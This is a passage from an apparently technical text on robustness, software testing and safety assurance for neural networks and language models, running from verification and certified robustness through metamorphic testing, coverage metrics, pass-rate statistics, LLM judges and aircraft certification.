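This is a proof for every stroke from 2.8 to 3.2 mm. It becomes harder when a unit might be either on or off within the range, because the tool must then consider both cases, and each such unit can double the number of cases. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Trying every combination would have meant up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so the solver put off splitting units into separate on and off cases for as long as it could. The Reluplex paper also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

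A method that takes less computation uses Lipschitz continuity, the limit on how fast an output can change. The tiny network's output changes by at most 5 per millimetre. At 3.0 mm the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the dividing line, so the answer can't change within 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 mm. *Lipschitz Thinking* calls this certification. A certificate gives a distance within which the answer is safe, rather than a verifier's yes or no for a given distance.

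The certified distance can be far smaller than the distance at which the network's answer changes. From a stroke of 3.0 mm, the nearest stroke that the network classifies as a 1 is 1 mm away. At δ = 0.2 mm, this method certifies none of the 100 usual digits, although the network is robust on 98 of them. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and a low figure may reflect a weak network or a weak proof. Designers can tighten the bound by building networks whose outputs change slowly. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites one such method, LipNeXt, intended for models with billions of parameters.

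Developers of verification tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The teams fixed their tools' settings before the organisers released the final tests, and every tool ran on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives the aim of the next round, in Lisbon, as comparing how fast the tools are and how large a network they can handle.

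Each problem in the competition consists of a network and a formal statement about its inputs and outputs. A proof applies only to that statement and that set of weights, so an engineer who retrains the network has to prove the statement again. The title of the 2026 paper on seeds indicates that certified robustness can vary enormously between networks that differ only in their random seed, so the new proof may not succeed.

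### Probabilistic robustness

Mangal and colleagues object that the worst case is the wrong standard where nobody is trying to fool the network. If a harmful change hardly ever happens, engineers may reasonably accept it. Their alternative uses the distribution D of real inputs. Draw two inputs, x and x′, at random from D. The network is probabilistically robust if

Pr(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

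This means that when two real inputs are close, their outputs are almost always close too. k is the limit on how fast the output may change, and ε is the share of exceptions that engineers will accept.

Take k = 2 and δ = 0.2 mm for the usual digits. Two digits drawn at random are close in 48.06 per cent of cases, nearly always because they have exactly the same stroke. The only close pairs that break the condition combine the 1.9 mm one with the 2.1 mm seven. Their outputs differ by 1, when the limit is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Such a pair turns up with probability

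2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002

and 0.0002 ÷ 0.4806 is about 0.0004, or one close pair in 2,400. The network passes if ε is 0.1 per cent and fails if it is 0.01 per cent.

A small disturbance could change the reading of two digits in every 100, but the definition counts a failure only when two rare digits turn up together, so the result does not measure how often a skipping pen causes an error. The definition also works poorly on whole images, since two invoices drawn at random will almost never be close pixel by pixel.

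Later work mostly starts from a single input and adds random noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that the network still gives the correct answer after a random change of limited size. If a pen or scanner alters each stroke by a random amount of up to 0.2 mm, with every amount equally likely, the 2.1 mm seven ends up anywhere from 1.9 to 2.3 mm. A quarter of that range is below 2 mm, so the seven's robustness is 75 per cent. The 1.9 mm one also scores 75 per cent and the other 98 digits score 100 per cent, so the average is 99.5 per cent.

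This version is easy to check by sampling, without access to the weights. As in ordinary reliability testing, if 3,000 random changes produce no error, the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also treat the network as a black box. Their measure gives an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on the network's mean squared error under a given amount of noise.

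Mangal and colleagues proposed a more elaborate check for their own definition. It runs two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes one input to the combined network. A range calculation like the one for the tiny network then finds regions that contain every pair that breaks the condition, along with some that don't. The program samples heavily inside those regions and adjusts the count for how rarely such pairs occur. This saves time, because a tester drawing close pairs of digits at random would need about 2,400 to find one failure. Mangal and colleagues did not test the method on real networks in their 2019 paper.

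Somebody also has to know the distribution D, and Mangal and colleagues expect that engineers usually won't. They suggest using a standard distribution instead, but then the probability describes that distribution and not the office's post. Neither version covers the German ones, because the usual suppliers' D doesn't include them and random noise of up to 0.2 mm doesn't turn any usual digit into a German one.

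### PRBench and the choice of training method

PRBench compares 229 image classifiers, trained by 13 methods on seven image datasets. The table shows some of its results for one kind of network on CIFAR-10. "Under attack" is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly after a strong attack. The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise changes each value by up to 0.03 or 0.12. All figures except the times are percentages.

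| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 3 |
| On images with random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 3 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 30 |
| Hybrid | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 160 |

The standard network has no worst-case robustness, but it keeps its correct answer under mild noise almost 98 per cent of the time. Anyone who calls it robust or fragile should therefore specify the definition.

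At each step of adversarial training, the computer alters images to make the network fail, then trains the network on them. This method was designed for the worst case, but in most of the comparisons it also did better under random noise than methods designed for noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also produces probabilistic robustness, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The hybrid method is slow because it looks for an altered image surrounded by as many other failures as possible.

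"For free" overlooks the first column. Because the noise scores leave out images that the network got wrong to begin with, they hide the 11 points of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training costs. Zhang and colleagues have a good reason for leaving these images out, since a network that sticks to a wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. But an accounts office cares about all its invoices. Multiplying the columns gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the noise:

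- Under mild noise, the standard network gets 93 per cent, the noise-trained one 93 per cent and the adversarially trained one 84 per cent.
- Under heavy noise, the figures are 45, 66 and 80 per cent.

The type of training noise also matters. A network trained on Gaussian noise, which is mostly small with occasional larger values, reaches 80 per cent accuracy under the heavy noise, matching adversarial training, and 93.3 per cent on unaltered images.

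Adversarially trained networks also lose more of their robustness on new images. At the 0.03 level, the adversarially trained network's noise score was 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 4.8 points lower for the network trained on random noise. On these figures, training with noise looks better for an office that receives genuine invoices through a decent scanner, but adversarial training looks better where somebody may tamper with the input, because the networks trained on noise fail completely under attack.

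### Robustness to distribution shift

The definitions so far start from familiar inputs and disturb them. The third approach compares accuracy under the familiar distribution D with accuracy under a new one, D′:

loss = A(D) − A(D′)

Suppose German 1s come to make up 20 per cent of the digits, while the rest look as before. The network still reads the rest correctly, so its accuracy falls by 20 points, from 100 to 80 per cent. Of the three definitions, only this one detects the problem. But the 20-point loss understates the problem for the German supplier, because the network misreads every 1 from that supplier.

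Engineers rarely know exactly what D′ will be. They can instead name a set U of distributions that might occur and report the worst loss over the whole set:

worst loss = max over D′ in U of [A(D) − A(D′)]

If the office expects German ones to make up between 0 and 30 per cent of its digits, the worst loss is 30 points. This bound may not hold for distributions outside U, such as one that includes a supplier who writes sevens with hardly any top stroke.

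The calculation is trivial, but somebody has to collect inputs from each new distribution and label them correctly, which can be expensive. If the true accuracy is 80 per cent, a sample of 400 digits measures it to within about 4 points. The office can't collect such a sample from a supplier it hasn't met.

Researchers have devised several scores of this kind, which Ben Braiek and Khomh summarise. The simplest divides accuracy on the shifted data by accuracy on the original data, which gives 0.8 for the digit network. Another, called effective robustness, accounts for the tendency of models with higher ordinary accuracy to do better on shifted data too. It is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the trend across many models. On the trend that Recht and colleagues found for their rebuilt ImageNet test, a model with 80 per cent accuracy on the old images should score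 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6 per cent on the new ones. If it scored 72 per cent, its effective robustness would be 3.4 percentage points.

### "Any circumstances" and "a variety of circumstances"

The 2011 catalogue of software qualities did not define robustness, but its extension for AI, ISO/IEC 25059, does. The first edition (ISO/IEC, 2023), as quoted by arc42, a project on documenting software architecture, defines robustness as how well an AI system maintains its "functional correctness under any circumstances".

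An earlier draft of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) lists some of the circumstances: unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs, external interference and harsh environmental conditions. The draft introduces the list with "including", so it does not narrow "any".

Taken literally, the definition can't be used to tell good systems from bad ones. If U contains every possible distribution, it contains one made up entirely of inputs that the component gets wrong. Worst-case accuracy is then zero for any component that makes mistakes, whether on one digit in a million or on half of them. According to the same standard's entry on functional correctness, AI systems do not usually give correct results "in all observed circumstances".

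ISO/IEC 25059 is a vocabulary and a checklist, and it leaves customers and suppliers to specify the circumstances for each product. If a supplier claims to meet its definition of robustness without specifying them, nobody can test the claim.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a milder definition, taken from another international document of 2022, which describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". While no fallible component could pass a test under all circumstances, this definition is too easy to satisfy because almost any component could pass under some variety of them. But in the same passage NIST also asks for accuracy tests on realistic data that represent the conditions of expected use.

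Ben Braiek and Khomh have a more usable definition. They call a model robust if changes to its input, within a stated domain of changes, don't push its performance below a stated tolerance. The tolerance depends on the job, and is tighter for a program that advises doctors than for a spam filter. For the digit network, an engineer might make a promise that can be checked, such as at least 95 per cent accuracy as long as no more than 5 per cent of the digits are German.

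National bodies voted on a draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 between December 2025 and March 2026. The draft, reproduced in CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), adds a quality model for AI services and a heading for environmental sustainability, but keeps the phrase "under any circumstances". The 2023 edition was still in force in June 2026.

The standards also do not clearly separate robustness from reliability. ISO/IEC 25059 classifies robustness as part of reliability, as a draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks points out, but engineers define reliability under fixed conditions. *LEAP* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on testing language software, confuses the two. It attributes to the IEEE a definition of robustness as the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time", which is the standard definition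 of reliability. It then defines robustness as a small drop in accuracy between one distribution and another, and its experiments use this second definition.

The terms "performance" and "generalizability" also cause confusion. The 2022 draft defined robustness as maintaining a level of "performance", which means speed to most software engineers and how well a system does its task to AI researchers. NIST treats robustness and generalizability as synonyms, whereas Ben Braiek and Khomh regard good results on new data similar to the training data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

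### Should robustness start from the model or from the environment?

Kang objects to research that only perturbs a model's input. A learned component is often deep inside a larger program and has no direct contact with the world. The pixels that reach it change because someone knocked the camera, snow fell, or a vandal altered a road sign. Engineers must work out which of these events are likely before they can know which input changes are worth testing. Kang considers this a task for requirements engineering.

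LEAP shows what can happen without that step. It searches for synonyms that make a text classifier change its answer, and it succeeded on an average of 79.1 per cent of the texts it tried. In one case, a classifier moved a news item from science and technology to business after LEAP changed "Web site" to "vane site" and "Business Week" to "job Week". The classifier has a real weakness, but whether it matters depends on who will be sending text to the program, since an attacker might write that sentence but no journalist would.

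Kang suggests borrowing methods from safety engineering. In a hazard and operability study, a team writes down each assumption about the environment and applies guide words such as MORE and NOT to it. For the accounts office, one assumption might be that suppliers write a 1 with a short top stroke. Applying MORE gives a 1 with a longer stroke, so the team anticipates the German supplier's handwriting before the first invoice arrives. The team then has to decide which deviations the system should handle. Kang would expect a self-driving car to cope with a failed sensor or extreme weather, but not with another driver who deliberately tries to hit it.

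The usual reply is that some environments are too open for anyone to list every condition in them. A car on public roads will eventually meet a fallen sofa or a horse in a high-visibility jacket, and nobody can write down everything that people might type to a language model. Ben Braiek and Khomh accept that engineers often fail to anticipate natural shifts. They still want testers to state which changes they are testing, and they suggest using artificial distortions to stand in for unforeseen changes.

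This reply holds only if a model that withstands the proxy changes also withstands the real ones. PRBench offers some evidence that robustness carries over between similar changes, since adversarially trained networks kept high scores under three closely related kinds of random noise. But a network's response to random noise gives little reason to expect that it will perform well on an unfamiliar style of handwriting.

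Kang proposes a monitor that checks the environment while the program runs. If it detects a deviation on the list, it starts the planned response. Kang doesn't claim that the list can be complete, so the monitor responds to any other deviation by triggering a fail-safe, such as an orderly shutdown.

The fail-safe works only if the monitor detects something new, and the German 1s would probably get past it. Their 2.5 mm strokes fall between the 2.1 and 3.0 mm already found on the office's 7s, so no single digit looks out of range. The network also outputs a confidence of 1.0 for each. A monitor that tracked the whole mix of strokes could detect a new cluster at 2.5 mm, but only after many invoices had arrived. A colleague who had lived in Germany could have warned the engineers on the first day.

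## Testing software that has no exact expected output

Once the engineers know about German handwriting, they can collect some German invoices, write down the correct payment dates and compare them with the network's answers. This is a classical test, which pairs a fixed input with a fixed expected output and passes only if the program produces that output. With learned components, testers often have no expected output to compare against, which software engineers call the test-oracle problem.

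### The test-oracle problem

Sometimes a right answer exists but takes too much work to find. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that detects malicious files. Even a security professional has trouble judging whether a file is malicious without running it, so nobody can label millions of them by hand. In other cases there are too many right answers to list. If the office has a language model write to suppliers about disputed invoices, thousands of different emails would be acceptable, and the model may write a different one each time.

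Fixed expected outputs still work for much of the program. For example, the hand-written rule that turns an invoice date into a payment date has one right answer for each input. Fixed outputs also work for code written by a language model, because testers can run it. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has tests for each problem, and any program that passes them counts as correct, however the model wrote it. Labelled invoices remain useful for testing the network, but they measure an error rate. If the network misreads one invoice in 1,000, it doesn't fail the test unless the test requires all 1,000 to be right.

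Where the expected output is a number, testers often accept anything close to it. One common check accepts a result r for an expected value e if

|r − e| < a + b|e|

where a is a fixed allowance and b is a share of the expected value. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, call this oracle approximation. They read test code from 11 open-source projects, including a self-driving system and a program that archives scanned documents. Every project used oracle approximation, and it appeared in 17 per cent of the test cases. Many other tests were conventional, such as passing in an invalid value and checking that the program raises an error. Tests of the score at which a classifier should say yes made up only 0.48 per cent. The projects tested 17 properties between them, but only 20 to 30 per cent of those properties received frequent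 tests.

The study describes what engineers test and does not measure how many faults the tests catch. It also covers only 11 projects, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### Metamorphic and property-based testing

Testing with a tolerance still requires an expected value. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing two outputs of the same program. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the outputs satisfy a metamorphic relation, a rule for how they must relate.

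Suppose the office's network also reads the total to pay. An invoice lists paper at £48.00, toner at £135.00 and delivery at £7.50. The tester runs the network and records its total, T(x). She then prints the same invoice with its fields in a different order, so that delivery comes first, and runs the network on the new page, x′. The order of the fields doesn't affect what the company owes, so

T(x′) = T(x)

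Both pages should give the same total, so if the network returns £190.50 for the first and £55.50 for the second, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can detect this without adding up the invoice, so she can run the test on thousands of unlabelled invoices. If the answers disagree for 40 of 1,000 pairs, at least 40 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 2 per cent on those pages.

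A pass is much weaker evidence, because an answer can be consistently wrong. A network that always ignores delivery charges returns £183.00 for both pages, so it passes. A program that always returns zero also passes. A second relation is that adding a £10 item should raise the total by £10. The program that returns zero fails this test, but the network that ignores delivery charges goes from £183.00 to £193.00 and passes again. Raising the delivery charge by £1 would expose the network's error, but the tester has to think of trying it.

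The tester can also build the program's own mistake into the relation. Suppose the relation is that an invoice dated one day later should fall due one day later, and she tests the old day-first program on the Ohio invoice dated 03/04/2026. If she also reads the date as 3 April, she changes it to 04/04/2026, the due date moves by one day and the program passes. If she knows that the supplier meant 4 March, she changes it to 03/05/2026. The due date then jumps from 3 May to 2 June, and the test correctly fails.

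Xiao and colleagues in effect test text classifiers with a metamorphic relation, which is that a small change of wording must not change the label. They take the model's label for the original text as the expected result. Read literally, this means that a model fails the test if it misclassifies the original but classifies the altered version correctly. The change must also preserve the meaning, and Xiao and colleagues criticise older tools for changes that did not, such as turning "Heavy combat" into "Heavy fierce" in a military report.

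In property-based testing, the tester states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for a counterexample. For example, no payment date may fall before the invoice date. The tester can also generate inputs from answers she has chosen. If she picks 5,000 dates and totals and has a computer print invoices from them, she knows what the network should read on every page. But the results apply only to printed pages like those, which lack flaws such as coffee stains unless someone adds them.

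Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, applied this idea to probabilistic programs, which estimate unknown quantities from data. They searched a widely used statistics textbook for checks that analysts make by eye, turned them into 17 automatic tests and tried these on 59 models. One example is a program that estimates the concentration of organisms in a liquid. Laboratory staff dilute the liquid repeatedly and record which samples still show growth. To test the program, the analyst chooses a concentration, simulates the samples it would produce and checks whether the program recovers that concentration.

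The study also found a weakness in mutation testing, in which engineers plant small faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them. The standard planted faults did not capture the mistakes that the 17 properties guard against, so a test suite that catches every planted fault could still miss a badly chosen statistical assumption.

### Neuron coverage

Testers also need some way of telling what they have left untested. For hand-written software they use code coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests run. It is almost useless for a neural network, which does much the same arithmetic on every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues examined, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the network's units, or neurons. They therefore proposed a new measure:

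neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test ÷ all units

The testing tool DeepXplore takes an unlabelled input and several networks trained for the same job. It alters the input step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate units that earlier tests did not. The disagreement serves as the oracle, because if one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. In one case, a network steered correctly on a photograph of a road but turned towards the guard rail on a slightly darker copy.

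DeepXplore found thousands of such errors in 15 networks, taking about a second for each on a laptop. Its inputs reached 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. Retraining on them raised accuracy by up to 3 per cent more than retraining on random or adversarial inputs. These good results don't show that coverage was responsible, because the tool also searched directly for disagreements between networks. Comparing networks also misses any error they all share, as voting does in N-version programming.

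Tests can reach full neuron coverage while checking little of a network's behaviour. In the two-unit network that distinguishes 1 from 7, with a threshold of zero, an ordinary 7 with a 3.0 mm top stroke activates both units, so a single test reaches 100 per cent coverage. Later researchers proposed finer measures, such as k-multisection coverage, which divides the range of outputs that each unit produced on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. The table uses five sections and assumes that the training digits were like those of the usual suppliers.

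| Digits tested | Neuron coverage | Five-section coverage | Misreadings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary 7 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| All four usual kinds of digit | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| The usual four and a 7 with a 2.5 mm stroke | 100% | 60% | 0 |
| The usual four and a German 1 with a 2.5 mm stroke | 100% | 60% | 1 |

The finer measure does reveal a gap in the tests, but adding a 7 would fill it as well as adding a German 1, even though only the German 1 exposes the fault.

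Researchers have added many variants. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares six and provides a tool that measures them all. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes variants that are based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, for example on whether a change of sign in one neuron changes the sign of the other.

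The strongest evidence against these measures comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each on three kinds of adversarial example, giving 100 models in total. They compared coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input can change before the model's answer might change. The correlation between neuron coverage and this score was between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, so models with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Adding tests that raised coverage also did not predict any gain in robustness after retraining.

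The negative correlation between coverage and robustness is weaker evidence against using coverage to choose tests than it seems. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through different models, so their result shows that coverage is a poor sign of a robust model. It doesn't show whether coverage helps a tester choose the set of tests that will find more faults in a single model.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) address that question more directly in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. On nine models and four datasets, they compared a coverage-guided tool with adversarial attacks, which use the model's calculations to find harmful changes to its input. The attacks found more failures. Retraining on images that raised coverage also worked no better than retraining on images that did not.

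One result does favour the coverage tools. Retraining on the failures found by the attacks did not fix those found by the coverage-guided tool, and the reverse was also true. The tool can rotate and blur images, which the attacks can't, but the result held when Yang and colleagues limited it to the kind of change the attacks make. A tester with enough time would therefore find more failures by using both methods.

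The case for coverage still relies heavily on an analogy with code. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that tests which run more statements are more likely to find faults, and that tests of a network should likewise track the activity of its neurons. In code, a bug stays hidden if no test runs the statement that contains it, but a network's mistakes rarely come from a single neuron. It is reasonable to look for more varied tests when coverage is low, but high coverage is poor evidence that the network works.

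### Pass rates and confidence intervals

Suppose the office uses a language model to answer suppliers' questions about payments, and requires at least 95 per cent of its answers to give the correct date. A tester draws 20 questions at random from the office's post, and the model gets 18 right, or 90 per cent. It might score differently on another 20 questions.

Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends the Wilson interval for results that can only be pass or fail. For an observed rate p̂ in n runs, its limits are

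(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 20, this becomes

(0.996 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192

or about 70 to 97 per cent. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would run from 77 to 103 per cent, which is impossible.

The Wilson interval includes 95 per cent but extends down to 70 per cent, so the test does not show whether the model meets the requirement. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time would score 18 or lower in about 26 per cent of such tests. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 would give a lower limit of only 84 per cent, and the tester would need 73 out of 73 to raise it to 95 per cent. If the model answered 180 of 200 questions correctly, the interval would be 85 to 93 per cent, and she could conclude that the model falls short.

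The 20 questions have to be different, since repeating a question shows only how much its answer varies. That variation matters too. Ortin cites a study of 829 programming problems in which ChatGPT's code varied substantially between attempts. Setting the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness of word choice, did not guarantee identical code.

Popular metrics can hide this variation. For example, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that is right half the time has a pass@5 of 97 per cent, because all five attempts fail only one time in 32. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can test five versions and keep the best, but less useful to the office, which sends suppliers the first answer.

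SafeLLM4SE is a proposed standard for testing language models that do software engineering work. Under the standard, testers should report the average result, how much results vary between runs, and how precisely they have measured the average. They should also record the date, the settings and the exact model version, because a provider may alter a model without changing its name. Testers start with a minimum number of runs and add more until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

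Ortin illustrates the method by comparing two models on the 164 problems in HumanEval. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved an average of 93.4 per cent of the problems over 30 full runs, and a small Qwen model solved 82.4 per cent over 67. Each interval was about one percentage point wide. The intervals apply only to these problems and don't measure how the models would do on others.

The example is also too easy to show what the method adds. Every Gemini run beat every Qwen run, so one run of each would have ranked them correctly. Models a point or two apart would be a better test. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough may also make the interval less reliable than its nominal 95 per cent, and Ortin says testers should assess the stopping rule and the interval together.

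### Flaky tests

A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code is called flaky. Engineers who see too many flaky failures may start to ignore real ones too. Any test that sets a pass threshold for a random output can be flaky. Suppose the office releases a new version of its model only if it answers at least 18 of 20 questions correctly. A version that is right 95 per cent of the time will fail this test about 8 per cent of the time, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time will pass it about 21 per cent of the time.

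Rerunning the test, the usual remedy, makes the second problem worse. If the engineers allow three attempts and accept any pass, the 80 per cent version passes half the time. Combining the results of all three attempts would be better, because the extra runs would then narrow the interval.

Openja and colleagues found that engineers accept approximate results partly because randomness and rounding make outputs differ between runs. However, a test that accepts a wider range of results misses more faults. Fixing the random seed makes a test repeatable, but the test then checks only one of the many ways the program could behave.

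Flaky tests may be less common in practice than in theory. Jarma and colleagues call a test theoretically flaky if it has any chance of both passing and failing on the same model. Tests for 14 of their 17 properties met this definition, but the vast majority of tests gave stable results when run repeatedly. Flakiness depended more on the complexity of the model than on the property being tested. However, they tested statistical models, and their findings may not apply to language models.

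### Release gates

A release gate turns test results into a decision about whether to release a new version. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant built on a language model. Every change to the program triggered a run through a bank of questions, and the gate compared five measures with fixed limits:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | at least 80% |
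| Research conversations in which the assistant kept the context | at least 90% |
| Response time at the 95th percentile | under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% |
| Answers needing evidence that gave a source | at least 80% |

The gate promotes a version that meets all five limits. It rejects one that falls below 70 per cent of any target, and holds anything in between for a person to examine.

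In 38 runs over four weeks, the gate promoted the version being tested 36 times and rejected it twice. Both rejections came at the start, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. The gate would have promoted both versions if it had not measured how often answers cited the sources they needed, while removing the safety measure would not have changed any decision. Maiorano concludes that missing sources were the best sign of a severe fault. But two rejections for the same reason are weak evidence, and the study apparently counts a fault as severe because it crosses the gate's own limit.

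The gate also does not account for sampling error. Two of the promoted runs had only 13 tests, and all of them passed for task completion. The Wilson lower limit for 13 out of 13 is 77 per cent, below the required 80.

This gate has been tried on a working system, though only one, which was not yet public. Many comparable ideas have had less testing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and release controls for machine learning. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer evaluated it under realistic conditions.

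### Language models as judges

The gate can check automatically whether an answer gives a source. Code that checks whether the answer addresses the question or invents a product feature is much harder to write. A second language model can judge both if testers give it written criteria, so they can test thousands of free-text answers without a person reading each one. The judge then becomes the oracle, and testers have to find out how often it is wrong.

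Maiorano gave 60 of the assistant's answers to two people and to an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gate had failed 20 of them and passed 40. The judge and the gate agreed on 63 per cent, mostly because they were checking different things. Sixteen of the gate's 20 failures were for slowness, which doesn't show in the text, and the judge accepted nine of those. The judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as cut-off text and invented feature names. This is worrying because the gate's average score for completed tasks was 98 per cent.

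The judge agreed with one person on 80 per cent of the answers and with the other on 73 per cent. The two people agreed with each other on 83 per cent. These figures look better than they are, because people who accept most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two people would have agreed on about 74 per cent of the answers by chance, so their κ was only 0.36. The judge's κ was 0.44 with one of them and 0.15 with the other. A judge can hardly match human opinion closely when the humans disagree this much. The judge also came from the same family of models as the assistant, so the two may have the same weaknesses.

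Judges that compare two answers can also favour one because of its position. A metamorphic test measures this by swapping the order of the answers, which should not change the winner. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023 with pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in about 65 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, so testers should repeat the check on the judge they use. A common precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match.

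A release could also pass or fail because the provider updated the judge, even if the program stayed the same. Maiorano used one judge with one set of instructions, so the study does not show how large this effect might be. An engineer can measure it by running the old and new versions of the judge on the same saved answers and counting how many verdicts change. To find out whether the new verdicts are better, she also needs people to mark those answers.

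## Assurance for learned components in safety-critical systems

An engineer can withdraw a bad version of the accounts office's program after it has paid some suppliers late, but the maker of an airliner or an emergency brake has to convince other people that the system is safe before anyone depends on it. Engineers call this work assurance. For aircraft, it leads to certification, which is formal approval by an authority. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues, most of them from French aircraft, rail and car companies, examined why learned components don't fit the usual approval process.

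### The certification gap

Aircraft engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed. They then assign its software a level, from E for no effect on safety to A for catastrophe, and higher levels require more rigorous work. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets out that work. Developers refine the requirements until a programmer can code from them, and keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, including robustness tests with out-of-range values and corrupted data. They then measure how much of the code the tests run, which the standard calls structural coverage.

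The tests come from the requirements, so if coverage measurement finds a branch that no test runs, that branch is either poorly tested or does something that nobody asked for. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a branch can change the outcome by itself.

None of this measures how often the software fails. The reasoning is that software has no random breakdowns, only mistakes in its design, and that stricter work leaves fewer mistakes.

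A learned component breaks this chain at the first link, because nobody can write a requirement for "recognise a pedestrian" that is detailed enough for a programmer to code. Delseny and colleagues suggest that the training data could count as the detailed requirements, but then no reviewer could trace one image to the weights it affected. The code is easy to review, but almost any input runs all of it, so full coverage no longer reveals unintended behaviour, which training may well have added. Some robustness test cases still apply, such as sending the network a black frame or a corrupted file, but no rule defines an invalid photograph of a street.

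Delseny and colleagues looked for precedents among systems that authorities already accept. A Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, also depends on statistics gathered from data. Authorities accept it under a standard for satellite navigation equipment, which prescribes tests based on detailed knowledge of satellite errors. Doing the same for learned components would require a new standard for each function. Commercial processors are too complicated for their buyers to inspect. Engineers trust them partly because millions have been in use for years with fewer and fewer reported errors, a history that a network trained for one aircraft lacks.

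The most promising case was the collision-avoidance system that researchers checked with Reluplex, in which a network of about 3 megabytes replaced 2 gigabytes of tables. The network's inputs are a few quantities such as distance and angle, so an engineer can write a requirement like "no strong alert if the other aircraft is far above" as a formula. Engineers can't yet do the same for a requirement about pedestrians in camera images, because nobody has a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

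### Operational design domains

If engineers can't specify everything a learned component must do, they can still limit the conditions it has to work in. A system's operational design domain states those conditions. In June 2020 a United Nations body adopted the first regulation for cars that take over the driving in certain conditions. As first adopted, it allowed automated lane keeping only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

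In Kang's terms, the regulation specifies part of E, the designers' assumptions about the environment. It makes the task much easier without improving the car's ability to recognise anything. But a driver whose car has broken down might still walk along the motorway, so the maker has to decide how the system will detect that it has left its domain and what it will do next.

The domain also determines which data the maker needs. Suppose the domain includes four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and six kinds of road. That makes 120 combinations, and the maker can check that its test images include all of them. Even then, the images may not represent the domain, because people also differ in clothing, posture and what they carry. One of the unsolved problems that Delseny and colleagues list is how to prove that a dataset represents its operational design domain.

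### From a safety requirement to evidence

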